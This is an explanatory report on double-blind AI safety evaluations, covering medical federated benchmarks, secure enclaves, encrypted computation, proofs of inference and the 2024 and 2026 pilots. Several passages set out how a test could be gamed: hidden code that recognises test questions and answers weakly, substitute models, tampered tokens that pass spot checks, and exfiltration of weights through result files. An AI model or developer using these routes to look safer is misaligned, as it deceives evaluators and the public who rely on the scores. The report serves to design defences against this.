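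1. The committee defines the medical task, the way experts must label the data, and the metrics. It registers three containers: one prepares data, one holds an example model and one calculates scores. The platform's administrator approves the benchmark.
2. The committee recruits data owners and model owners, by invitation or through an open call.
3. Each model owner packages its model in a container and runs a compatibility test. If the model passes, the committee decides whether to admit it.
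4. Each hospital runs the data-preparation container, which converts its data to the common format, looks for anomalies and corrupted files, and calculates summary statistics. The hospital decides whether to upload the statistics, and the committee decides whether to admit the dataset.
5. The hospital downloads the models, reviews them for safety and approves the run. Each model produces its predictions, and the metrics container compares them with the experts' labels and writes a file of results.
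6. The hospital reads that file and decides whether to upload it. The platform combines the approved results and shares them according to the committee's policy.

The server records where to find each container and how to verify it, who ran which model on which dataset, and the approved results. It stores no models or patient data. Karargyris and colleagues added further safeguards in the 2021 design: new code gets no network access and only limited access to the hospital's files, and different benchmarks share the same well-checked scoring code.

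The hospital's approval in step 6 protects patients, but in a safety test it would let an evaluator suppress a score after reading it. MedPerf does not require results to stay sealed until the last site has finished, although a committee could write such a rule into its policy.

MedPerf is also meant to shorten the legal work. Hospitals usually need a data agreement before they share anything, and negotiating one can take several months or more. Because the platform sets most of the technical safeguards in advance, the partners can use a standard agreement with basic terms, such as a ban on reverse-engineering the models. A standard agreement would probably save less time in a safety test, where each evaluator has its own secrecy rules and the developer has more to lose.

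Early users reported problems that any organiser could expect. The documentation was thin, the software recorded too little about errors, and the platform gave so little information about the datasets that administrators had to inspect each pairing of model and dataset by hand.

A single project can train a model and then test it. In a study of brain scans from patients treated for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, hospitals trained a model on 10,208 scans at 53 sites. Seven sites then tested it on 1,568 scans, as MLCommons reports. The test sites, spread across several time zones, worked on their own schedules, which the synchronised rounds of federated averaging would not have allowed.

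### The Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge

The largest test of the method with detailed public results is the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge. The models had to mark three regions of a glioblastoma on MRI scans. Zenk and colleagues tested 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents, using 2,625 patients' scans. Five were new entries, and the other 36 came from an earlier competition. The hospitals kept their test scans on their own servers, and MedPerf delivered the models.

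The organisers first tried the process at a few sites and listed the problems. Every institution then ran a reference model on practice cases, to expose technical faults, and on its own scans, to expose faults in the data. Even so, setting up all the sites took several weeks. Teams had submitted their models as Docker containers, which some hospitals' IT departments did not allow, so the organisers converted the containers to another format. They solved most other problems remotely, using log files, emails and video calls, and the slow exchange of messages became the main bottleneck.

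An evaluator with secret questions could not send its log files so freely, which is a good reason to do the full dry run on harmless questions, when everyone can still read the logs.

Computing time was a smaller problem. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor, or about 75 seconds per model for each patient. A single machine would have needed about 94 days for all 2,625 patients, but the hospitals could work in parallel. Five institutions completed only some of the runs, mainly because their graphics processors could not run older models. A standard base container that the organisers had recommended for new entries ran everywhere.

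Zenk and colleagues measured accuracy partly with the Dice score:

Dice = 2|Y ∩ Ŷ| / (|Y| + |Ŷ|)

Y is the region that the experts marked, Ŷ is the region that the model marked, and Y ∩ Ŷ is their overlap. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Two experts marking the same tumour typically reach about 0.83. The top-ranked model had a median above 0.9 at most institutions, but the models as a group did noticeably worse at four institutions. The best models had similar scores at any given institution, but their scores varied much more between institutions. A developer who had tested at only one hospital would have learned rather little about how the model would do elsewhere.

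Some of the failures occurred at institutions that had contributed other patients to the training data, so unfamiliar scanners or patients cannot explain them all. The organisers could examine individual failures only among the scans they held centrally. For the rest, they had scores but often lacked the patient and scanner details that might have explained them. A safety organiser would face the same limit, because they would receive a surprising score from the laboratory without the questions that produced it.

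The ranking gave every institution equal weight. At each institution, the organisers ranked the models on two accuracy measures for each of the three tumour regions in every patient. They averaged these ranks over the institution's patients, which gave each model six average ranks, and then averaged over the institutions. They excluded four institutions where too many runs had failed.

Suppose model X does better at a hospital with 500 patients, and model Y does better at two hospitals with 50 patients each. Weighting patients equally favours X, while weighting hospitals equally favours Y. Zenk and colleagues weighted institutions equally because each had its own kind of data and they did not want the largest to dominate. Their method suits a competition, but the developer in the opening case could not use it to learn whether its model is dangerous, because a rank only compares a model with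 other models.

One entry came close to training during the test. Most networks of this kind use internal averages fixed during training, but Team Sanctuary's model, which came ninth of the 41, recalculated them for each test scan. Because it processed one scan at a time and carried nothing over from one patient to the next, the order of the patients still made no difference. If it had kept a running average, each patient's result would have depended on the patients before.

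The experts' markings also contained errors. After the competition, 16 institutions let an organiser inspect 1,201 cases, and 125 of them had major faults, including empty markings, duplicate scans and blood labelled as tumour. Excluding these cases did not change the results significantly. More than half of the test cases never had this check.

MLCommons, describing a later study in the same programme, calls data preparation a major bottleneck and blames some of the uneven quality on each institution using its own experts. It is considering having a central pool of experts label scans remotely, but secret tests mostly rule this out.

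Zenk and colleagues found a check that an evaluator could do alone. They sorted the cases by how closely a strong model agreed with the experts, and the fifth with the least agreement contained 54 per cent of the major errors. An evaluator could similarly recheck the answers in its key that a capable model disagrees with. It would need to run the model privately, or the check would expose the questions.

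### MedPerf in secure enclaves

MedPerf originally protected patients' data much better than models. A hospital received the model in a container on its own computers, and Karargyris and colleagues acknowledged that this created a different kind of risk. They left model owners to protect their own models and planned to add features for this later. Even in medicine, a surgical AI competition struggled to attract companies because nobody could guarantee that their models would be protected during the evaluation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

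An early experiment with secure enclaves focused on protecting the data. MLCommons worked with Intel and Notre Dame on a prototype in which a hospital placed its dataset in an enclave, along with a program that enforced the hospital's rules for using the data. The program and the enclave checked each other before any model could run on the data.

In August 2026, MLCommons and Google Cloud launched a version of MedPerf that protects both the patient data and the model's code. According to *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026), hospitals, other participants and Google itself cannot see either during a test. The FeTS researchers already use this version. In one example from their work, a model reached 95 per cent accuracy at one institution and 63 per cent at another.

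The Future of Privacy Forum describes how the parties set up such a test. They rent a protected virtual machine from a cloud company. The hospital encrypts its data, uploads it to secure storage and keeps control of the key. The developer uploads its model under a separate key. The machine gets access to the patient data only after it passes attestation. The test then runs inside the machine, and only combined results leave it, encrypted.

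In the original workflow, the data stayed on the hospital's own computers, but in the cloud version the encrypted data leave the hospital, and its control over them depends on the key and the hardware. Many hospitals may accept that, but a weapons laboratory with classified test questions may not be allowed to upload them even in encrypted form.

The cloud version has also moved from single chips to clusters. Large language models often need several chips at once, so the method would otherwise be of little use for frontier models. MLCommons has proposed the system for safety testing, but the published work on it is still medical. The double-blind tests of a Google model by AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used separate software, OpenMined's PySyft, which also ran in enclaves on Google's cloud.

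### Why medical tests are easier

The FeTS hospitals could show an organiser nearly half of their test cases after the competition, because a leaked brain scan can harm a patient's privacy but does not help anyone build a weapon. The nuclear laboratory could not show an organiser its test cases at any stage, since its answer key stays hazardous after the test.

The FeTS models are also small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Each model takes a scan and produces an outline, which a formula scores. A cyberattack task, by contrast, may take an agent hours and require a network. An evaluator that copied MedPerf's ban on network access would have to build a closed imitation of the internet inside the test environment. Grading may also need an expert or a second model, and the grader has to see the secret material.

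Hospitals in a MedPerf benchmark all use the same task, labelling rules and scoring code. Only the patients differ, so scores of 0.9 at one hospital and 0.6 at another measure the same thing. The institute, the laboratory and the non-profit each have their own tasks and grading rules, which the others cannot read.

The developer's interests differ too. A medical developer wants a high score and will complain if a faulty installation lowers it. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a lower score makes the model look safer, so the developer has little reason to question whether the installation was faulty. The five FeTS institutions with incomplete runs were easy to spot because their results were missing, but a broken tool that makes an agent fail every cyberattack task produces a score of zero, the same score an agent incapable of the attacks would get.

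## Choosing where the model and the test meet

For each evaluator, the organiser must decide which computer will hold both the model and the questions, and who can read its memory. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) sorts the options by whom the two sides have to trust. The test can go to the developer, or the model can go to the test's owner. Both can go to a third party that everyone trusts, or to a secure enclave. In the fifth arrangement, the two sides compute on encrypted data and rely on cryptography alone. Beyond these five, an evaluator can publish its questions with scrambled answers, and a developer can prove mathematically which model it ran.

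### The developer's interface and a promise

In the easiest arrangement, the evaluator sends its questions to the model through the developer's interface, and the developer promises not to log them. The developer could read every question, but the evaluator keeps the answer key and grading rules, and sees only the model's replies. This costs little more than the tokens. Most tests that need only the model's answers will work this way, including long agent tasks, because the evaluator can keep its practice network on its own machines and exchange only text with the model. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the developer can open a private interface to the version of the model without safeguards.

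The evaluator has to trust the developer's record-keeping as well as its honesty. Rajore and colleagues point out that even a well-meaning developer may struggle to recognise test questions among its users' data and filter them out. They cite a survey of research papers, 42 per cent of which may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks in total. The researchers who wrote those papers had used forms of access that did not rule out training on their conversations. The survey therefore shows how easily tests leak when the developer has not promised to keep them out of training, but it does not measure how often developers break such a promise.

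The evaluator also has to trust the developer about which model is answering. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes that a customer can hardly detect from the replies, such as a smaller model, more coarsely rounded weights or a reduced reasoning budget. A provider would normally make these changes to save money, but they would also tend to lower the score in a danger test.

An evaluator that uses the interface should assume that its questions may not be reusable afterwards. MLCommons keeps a reserve of AILuminate prompts that no model has ever processed, and an evaluator with such a reserve can risk losing part of its test. For an evaluator without one, the main burden of this arrangement is writing new questions.

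### Handing over the weights

If the weights go to the evaluator instead, the test never leaves its owner. This is simple for a model whose weights are already public. For any other model, the developer has to trust the evaluator to be honest and to protect the weights from theft. Everyone who relies on the score also has to trust that the evaluator ran the test properly, since nobody else observed it.

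In return, the evaluator can run the widest range of tests. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels, from access to the model's answers with minimal information about it to full access to its internals with comprehensive information. An evaluator with the weights can work at the highest level. According to Trask and colleagues, such an evaluator can read and steer the model's internal activity, check the exact probability of each token, and repeat a test offline with identical results. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

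The evaluator also needs hardware that can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs thirteen graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece just to hold the weights. A non-profit would probably have to rent these processors from a cloud company, which the developer would then have to trust too.

A neutral third party could hold the model and all the tests, so that evaluators wouldn't have to host the model themselves. But it would see everyone's secrets, and a thief could steal them all by breaking into one place. The nuclear laboratory could use the third party only if that party's staff and building had the necessary clearance.

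### Publishing hashed answers

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes a test that anyone can run without permission from the test's owner. The questions are public, but the answers appear only as hashes, so a reader can check an answer without being able to look it up. Several experts write the test with an auditor, who never reads an answer:

1. Each expert writes questions with short, exact answers, hashes every answer together with its question, and sends the auditor the questions and hashes.
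2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, without the hashes. The experts answer those they are sure of, hash these answers in the same way and send them back.
3. The auditor discards questions that too few experts answered, and questions on which the hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashed answers. A developer puts the questions to its model, hashes the replies and counts the matches.

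Hashing the question along with the answer is a form of salting, a precaution borrowed from password storage. It forces an attacker to hash a long list of likely answers again for each question, instead of hashing the list once and comparing the results with every question.

Nobody can feasibly run a good hash backwards, but anyone can hash guesses until one matches. Bricman therefore chooses a deliberately slow method, which takes about a minute per hash on one core of an ordinary processor and uses 100 megabytes of memory. With n possible answers, c cores and t minutes per hash, trying them all takes about n·t/c minutes, and never less than t. At one minute per hash, the worst cases are:

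| Possible answers | One core | 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (yes or no) | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 4 (multiple choice) | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| 10,000 (a list of chemicals) | 7 days | 10 minutes |
| 10 million | 19 years | 7 days |

The method is therefore useless for multiple-choice tests and weak for any question whose answer is on a list. A language model makes guessing even easier. If the right answer is among its first hundred attempts, one processor core can find it within 100 minutes. Bricman replies that such a model already had part of the knowledge. That is fair for current models, but the hashes stay public and later models will need fewer guesses.

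Answers also have to be exact, because one different character produces a different hash. The name of a chemical can be checked this way, but an explanation of how to grow a virus or a piece of working attack code cannot. Bricman worries that the public questions could draw attention to dangerous subjects, and suggests mixing in less sensitive ones. If only a tenth of the questions are sensitive, however, a model could miss all of them and still score 90 per cent, or get only those right and score 10 per cent.

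The developer runs the test on its own computers, so it doesn't have to trust anyone, and the only extra work is the hashing. But it can report any score it likes, so outsiders have to trust it. Hashed answers are therefore better for a developer's private checks than for an outside evaluation. They also don't keep evaluators' questions secret from one another, since each expert reads all the others' questions in step 2.

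### What enclaves cost

A double-blind evaluation in a secure enclave requires both sides to trust the hardware's maker and the software inside the enclave. Rajore and colleagues measured how much running time this protection adds. They ran four public models on a machine with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, first unprotected and then in the chip's protected mode. They also ran the models with EzPC, a system for joint computation on encrypted data. The times are in milliseconds per test item, averaged over ten items.

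| Model | Unprotected | Enclave | Encrypted | Data exchanged for the whole test when encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (language) | 1.37 | 1.61 | 1,322 | 1,442 GB |
| Airavata (Hindi language) | 8.32 | 8.45 | 12,157 | 75,711 GB |
| Llama2-7B (language) | 52.98 | 53.54 | 12,269 | 198,997 GB |
| VGG16 (images) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 329 | 3,167 GB |

The enclave added about 18 per cent to the running time of BERT, a small model, and 1 per cent to that of Llama2-7B. Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia's engineers, put the overhead at under 5 per cent.

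Enclaves without graphics processors are far more expensive. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B in an Amazon enclave with only ordinary processors. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies, then repeated the tests outside the enclave.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct on the knowledge test |
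|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, eight cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, graphics processor | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave was about 100 times slower than the graphics processor, and inference on it cost about 48 times as much. The paper's summary gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times, but the prices in the table show that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Adding the enclave multiplied the cost by a further 2.2, mostly because it needed a larger machine, with a higher rent, to get four free cores. On that machine, it ran only 10 per cent slower than the ordinary processor without an enclave.

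This explains why enclaves with graphics processors add so much less overhead. The graphics processor does its arithmetic in parallel at the usual speed, and most of the extra work is encrypting the data that pass between it and the main processor. A large model does a great deal of arithmetic for each question, so encryption adds relatively little time. Schnabl and colleagues cautiously estimated a fivefold overhead for such an enclave, well above what Rajore and colleagues had measured.

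Speed determines which tests are possible. If one of the institute's cyberattack tasks takes an agent a million tokens, the run lasts more than six days at the processor enclave's speed and under an hour and a half at the graphics processor's. The enclave's memory is also limited. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model's weights to four bits each to make it fit, which probably accounts for part of the lower score on the knowledge test. In a danger test, a loss of seven points could hide a capability that the full model has.

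With suitable chips, the main constraint is people's time. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review now delay double-blind evaluations more than computing does. Song adds that enclaves require particular graphics processors and do not work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer that runs its model on TPUs or Trainium would have to adapt it to a supported processor before using an enclave.

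Schnabl and colleagues also designed a way to link the test to the model that the public later uses. If the model needs compressing, an enclave does it and signs a statement linking the original's hash to the compressed version's. Another enclave runs the test, then publishes to a public log a signed statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Users can later talk to the model in an enclave that runs only the version with the matching hash. For a joint release, the log entry would have to wait or contain only a sealed result.

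An enclave can also help detect bad questions. A confidential test may be poor without its owner knowing or admitting it. Rajore and colleagues let an auditor pick questions at random and inspect them. If fewer than 95 per cent of the questions are good, the chance that 100 random questions all pass is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

The owner first commits to every question cryptographically, which works like handing over locked boxes whose contents it can no longer change. The enclave then checks that the questions it receives are the ones in the boxes. This stops the owner from showing the auditor a better test than the one it uses. The drawback is that the auditor reads 100 questions, which may be half of the non-profit's test. At the laboratory, the auditor would need clearance.

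### Computing on encrypted questions

EzPC uses secure multi-party computation, in which the developer and the evaluator each run part of the calculation on disguised numbers. In the simplest versions, a developer splits a weight of 3 into two random-looking parts, say 10 and −7, and sends the evaluator only the −7. The evaluator disguises its questions in the same way. Each side can add its parts alone, but the two sides must exchange messages to multiply, and a language model multiplies billions of numbers for every token.

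The main burden is the volume of messages. For Llama2-7B, they totaled about 39 gigabytes per test item, which would take about 13 seconds to send over the experiment's 24-gigabit connection. The measured time was 12.3 seconds, so the network probably limited the speed. At that rate, all 5,153 items would take about 17.6 hours, compared with less than five minutes in an enclave. That might be acceptable for a short test of a small model, but hardly for testing an agent.

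Neither side has to trust a chip maker, but both must know the model's architecture, which a frontier developer usually keeps secret. Efficient versions such as EzPC also assume that both sides run the protocol as written, and versions that don't assume this are slower.

Fully homomorphic encryption needs less communication between the two parties. The evaluator encrypts a question, the developer's computer runs the model on it without decrypting it, and only the evaluator can read the result. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, ran all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B this way on one H100, with an input of 128 tokens. That is about 100 words, while an agent's task can run to many thousands of tokens. Llama-3-8B was also the largest of the three models in *Cachemir* (2026), another such system, and frontier models are more than a hundred times larger.

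Some newer work hides only the questions. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol for models with public weights. It could help an evaluator who lacks the hardware to run such a model, but it does not protect a developer's secret weights.

### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof of inference rules out a switch to another model, either during the test or afterwards, once the public starts using the model. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, then attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it, as Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains. The evaluator can check the proof without trusting the developer or a chip maker. But the developer still runs the model on readable questions, so the evaluator must again rely on a promise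 not to log them.

Proofs have become much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the 2024 system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one inference by Llama-2-7B. Anthropic and its academic partners have since built FlashProve and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in about 17 seconds. Per graphics processor, proving takes 72 to 94 times as much work as running the model normally.

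FlashProve also hides the weights, which a frontier developer would insist on. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that it handles windows of only 1,024 tokens, and that by default each proof checks only the model's most likely next token. That is enough for a multiple-choice answer. An optional setting checks every token of a longer reply, but by a looser standard.

Solberg's own system, Sable, covers whole replies, including the random choices between likely words. It proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. Proving the tokens took 41 to 50 times as long as computing them. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model, so Solberg intends Sable for public models.

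Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which differs slightly from the one developers normally serve. The most likely token in Sable's version matched the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions. For two other models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics, which is close enough for many tests. In an agent's run, though, one different token early on can change everything that follows.

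Song avoids the stand-in by checking random samples of the normal computation. This saves work but weakens the guarantee. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, and they may be adequate for that purpose. A developer that wanted its model to look safe would need to change far fewer tokens. Stricter settings are possible, but lowering the tolerance from a half to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

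The spot-check in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes milliseconds, but its proofs contain some of the model's weights. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) tries to provide both protections by using encrypted computation to check the model as well, but it still has the overhead of encryption.

Proofs could also fix one weakness of hashed answers. Bricman hoped in 2023 that developers would be able to certify their scores, and a system like FlashProve now makes this partly possible for short answers. The developer could still lower the score by choosing a poor prompt, unless the evaluator sets the prompt too.

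### A choice for each evaluator

The three evaluators do not have to use the same arrangement, provided that they all test the same version of the model.

| Arrangement | Institute: cyberattack tasks | Laboratory: classified questions | Non-profit: virology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | For tasks it can afford to lose | No, the questions cannot leave | For questions it can afford to lose |
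| Weights in readable form | For tests of internals, if the developer agrees | Possible, if the developer agrees | Unlikely, the developer would refuse |
| Hashed answers | No, most tasks have no short answer | No, the questions would be public | Only for rare, exact answers |
| Enclave in a cloud | Yes, with a closed practice network | Probably forbidden, even encrypted | Yes |
| Enclave on the evaluator's premises | Yes, but it must buy the machine | Yes | Too expensive |
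| Encrypted computation | Too slow | Too slow, and needs a link outside | Small models only |
| Proof of the model | Runs are too long | No, the developer reads the questions | An extra check on the interface |
| **Choice** | **Cloud enclave** | **Enclave in the classified facility** | **Cloud enclave** |

The non-profit has the easiest decision because its questions and answers are text, and a cloud enclave can run the test at nearly normal speed. If a second model grades the answers, it also has to fit inside the enclave. Human graders would have to receive the answers encrypted and read them on the non-profit's own machines.

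The institute can build its practice network inside the enclave, or keep it on its own machines and connect it to the enclave by a link that carries only text. The developer would want a strict limit on how much data the link can carry, because someone could otherwise use it to copy the weights out. A few questions about the model's internal activity might still require the readable weights, and the institute would have to negotiate that access separately.

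The laboratory's choice is the most awkward. The developer has to send encrypted weights into a building that its staff may not be allowed to enter, and someone has to bring the enclave's attestation out before the developer releases the key. The machine must be large enough for the uncompressed model, or the laboratory will test a different version from the one the other two parties test. Security rules may also prevent the machine from ever leaving. If the developer doesn't trust an enclave in a weapons laboratory's hands, it must either send the readable weights under guard or give up the test.

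### When more evaluators join

If the non-profit were the only evaluator, the developer's interface might well be the right choice. Setting up an enclave takes months of lawyers' and engineers' time, and the non-profit could spend less by replacing its questions after each test instead. The case for an enclave is stronger when the institute and the laboratory join, because the parties can share much of the preparation. The developer packages the model once, and the evaluators can share a review of the common software. Each newcomer then brings only its own questions, test code and agreement. An enclave that starts empty for each visit also keeps the evaluators' secrets from one another, however many there are.

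Handing over readable weights becomes riskier with each additional evaluator. If each site independently has a 2 per cent chance of losing its copy, the chance that at least one of N copies gets out is 1 − 0.98^N, which is 2 per cent for one site, 6 per cent for three and 18 per cent for ten. Hashed answers also scale badly. Adding experts makes the consensus on each answer more reliable, but it also increases the number of people who read all the questions.

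Proofs of inference require a one-time setup that several evaluators can share. FlashProve needs about 39 minutes to commit to a model, and that commitment covers some 16 million requests, so a tenth evaluator adds only the computation for its own proofs. All ten can also compare commitments to confirm that they tested the same weights.

A large group that relies on enclaves has to decide how many chip makers to trust. If everyone uses the same maker's hardware, one serious flaw could expose the weights and all the tests. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several makers' enclaves. This makes the score more credible, but a flaw in any of the enclaves could then expose the weights and the test. The organiser could instead divide the evaluators between two makers. A single flaw would then expose only some of the tests, but a flaw in either maker's hardware could expose the developer's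 weights. The developer will therefore prefer a single maker, while the evaluators as a group have some reason to want two.

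## Running the test inside a secure enclave

In the opening case, all three evaluators ended up with an enclave, two in a cloud and one in a classified building. Whoever operates the host machine could try to read the data on it, or to run a different program from the one requested and send back false results. Trask and colleagues call these violations of privacy and of veracity. An enclave makes both much harder, provided that the chip's own secrets stay protected and the software inside the enclave is sound.

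### Keys inside the chip

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, a valid signature no longer proves that it came from a genuine chip.

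The chip encrypts the enclave's working memory with a different key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory. The cloud company can switch the machine off, but it should see only encrypted data.

A large language model also needs a graphics processor, whose identity must be verified separately. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works with Nvidia's chips. Software in the enclave sends a fresh random number to the graphics processor, which returns a signed report containing that number and measurements of its firmware and settings. The software traces the signature back to Nvidia, checks that Nvidia has not revoked the certificates, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values. The main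 processor and the graphics processor also agree on a key and encrypt everything that passes between them.

### Why strangers can trust the software

An attestation contains a hash of the software in the enclave. Someone who has never seen that software can't tell from the hash what it does. Trask and colleagues make the hash useful in three ways.

The first is to measure every layer. The firmware hashes the core of the operating system before starting it, the operating system hashes the next layer, and so on up to the testing program, so the signed report covers the whole stack. The enclave also creates a temporary key pair when it starts and puts the public key in the report, which ensures that the developer's encrypted connection ends in that enclave rather than in another machine that can show a valid report.

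Reproducible builds let anyone check that the hash matches the public source code, because compiling that code always produces the same file, bit for bit. Without this, the laboratory would know that the enclave runs some fixed program but not which one. The laboratory could rebuild the software itself, while the non-profit could rely on a rebuild by someone it trusts. One honest rebuild that produces a different hash is enough to expose a substituted program.

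Each party then checks the attestation report for itself before sending any secret. It follows the signature back to the chip maker and compares every measurement with the expected value. It also confirms that the report contains a random number it has just chosen, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

Chip makers do not publish the source code of the lowest layers, their processors' internal software. Trask and colleagues accept this, since everyone already relies on the chip maker to sign the attestation. These closed layers are also identical for every customer, so a cloud company cannot plant a version that targets one evaluator. An evaluator can refuse any machine that runs too old a version of this software.

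A matching hash does not guarantee that an enclave is running only the code that was checked. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports 28 issues in a real enclave service, eight of them severe. In one case, the system loaded configuration files after it had taken the hash, so an insider at Meta could have used such a file to load malicious code without changing the hash.

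Schambach and colleagues found another way to attack the enclave, through Kubernetes, a program many clouds use to manage software on large numbers of machines. Its administrators can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine that gives them full control over it. Schambach and colleagues address this by releasing decryption keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and by disabling the functions that copy out memory. A reviewer working for the evaluators should therefore also ask what the enclave loads after the measurement and who can log in.

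### When both sides bring secret code

An enclave is simplest to use when the data are secret and the program is public. Suppose two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One starts an enclave running an open-source program that accepts two balances, names the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the attestation and then send their balances.

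A safety test is harder because the code is secret too. The developer's code for running the model reveals how the model is built, and the evaluator's code may contain its grading rules. But if neither side can read the other's code, the developer's program could copy the questions out of the enclave, or the evaluator's program could copy the weights.

Trask and colleagues solve this by breaking the code into small pieces. A secret program consists of functions, which consist of smaller functions, down to basic operations such as adding two tables of numbers. These operations come from open-source libraries such as PyTorch, so they are not secret, and anyone can see which ones can open a network connection.

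The developer can therefore redact the secret parts of its code, as long as the enclave confirms that those parts call only operations on an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator reads the list and the rest of the code, and can be fairly confident that the hidden parts cannot leak its questions. The evaluator can redact its own code in the same way, using a list that also excludes operations that could expose the developer's secrets. OpenMined's PySyft manages the exchange and approval of code, and a companion program, syft-restrict, checks the redactions.

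The approved list restricts where data can go, but it does not ensure that the model's answers are genuine. Neural networks consist largely of additions and multiplications, so hidden code made of permitted operations could still recognise a type of question and give a weaker answer. The result file is allowed to leave the enclave and, without a size limit, could carry a good part of the weights, so the developer will want to cap its size as well as review the code that writes it.

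### The seven steps

With these parts in place, a double-blind evaluation with PySyft runs as follows:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its questions and test code, and the two confirm that they want to proceed.
2. One party starts the enclave, perhaps in a rented cloud, and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
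3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each party can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on. With a standard interface, they can skip this step.
5. Each party uploads its real code, redacted where necessary, and its secret material.
6. Each party receives the other's redacted code, with an attestation that the hidden parts use only approved operations. It reviews the code and tells the enclave whether it approves.
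7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one party or both, as they chose when they submitted the code.

The questions and weights enter the enclave in step 5, before either side has approved the other's code in step 6. This is safe only because the enclave runs nothing without both approvals, so the reviewers should examine the part of the common software that enforces this most closely.

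A developer that hosts the enclave could switch it off during a danger test that seems likely to go badly. The developer would have to guess, since it cannot see the answers. The written agreement should require the parties to record and repeat any interrupted run. Step 7 would also have to change for a joint release, because the enclave would need to produce a sealed result.

### The 2024 pilot

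*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a first trial of the procedure, which OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

Each organisation set up a server that held its material and a mock version of it. A researcher wrote the test using the mock versions and submitted it with rules about inputs, outputs and how the code could run. Both organisations read and signed all the code, and a shared log recorded every action. The test ran on Microsoft's cloud, on an AMD CPU and an Nvidia H100 GPU. After the enclave delivered the result, it deleted what remained and shut down.

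Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People's work took the other 26 minutes and 52 seconds, or 96 per cent of the total.

That share would be much lower in a long test, since this one used only five rows and a tiny model, which need almost no computation. But 27 minutes is probably far too little for a real evaluation. The participants had already set up their servers, had no real secrets to argue about, and could see the whole model architecture, which a frontier developer would want to hide. Even so, they found the amount of technical detail tiring and asked for something as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

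### The Gemini pilot

The 2026 pilot used real confidential material from both sides. AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Google announced the tests in August, and the technical paper, *Double Blind Evals*, describes them in detail.

For the AVERI test, Google loaded the uncompressed weights into an enclave on its own cloud, with an Intel main processor and one H100. The prompts came from MLCommons' unreleased AILuminate reserve and covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, which its staff graded. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context.

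The paper shows that two organisations could run their secret prompts on a secret model, but it gives no safety scores for either test.

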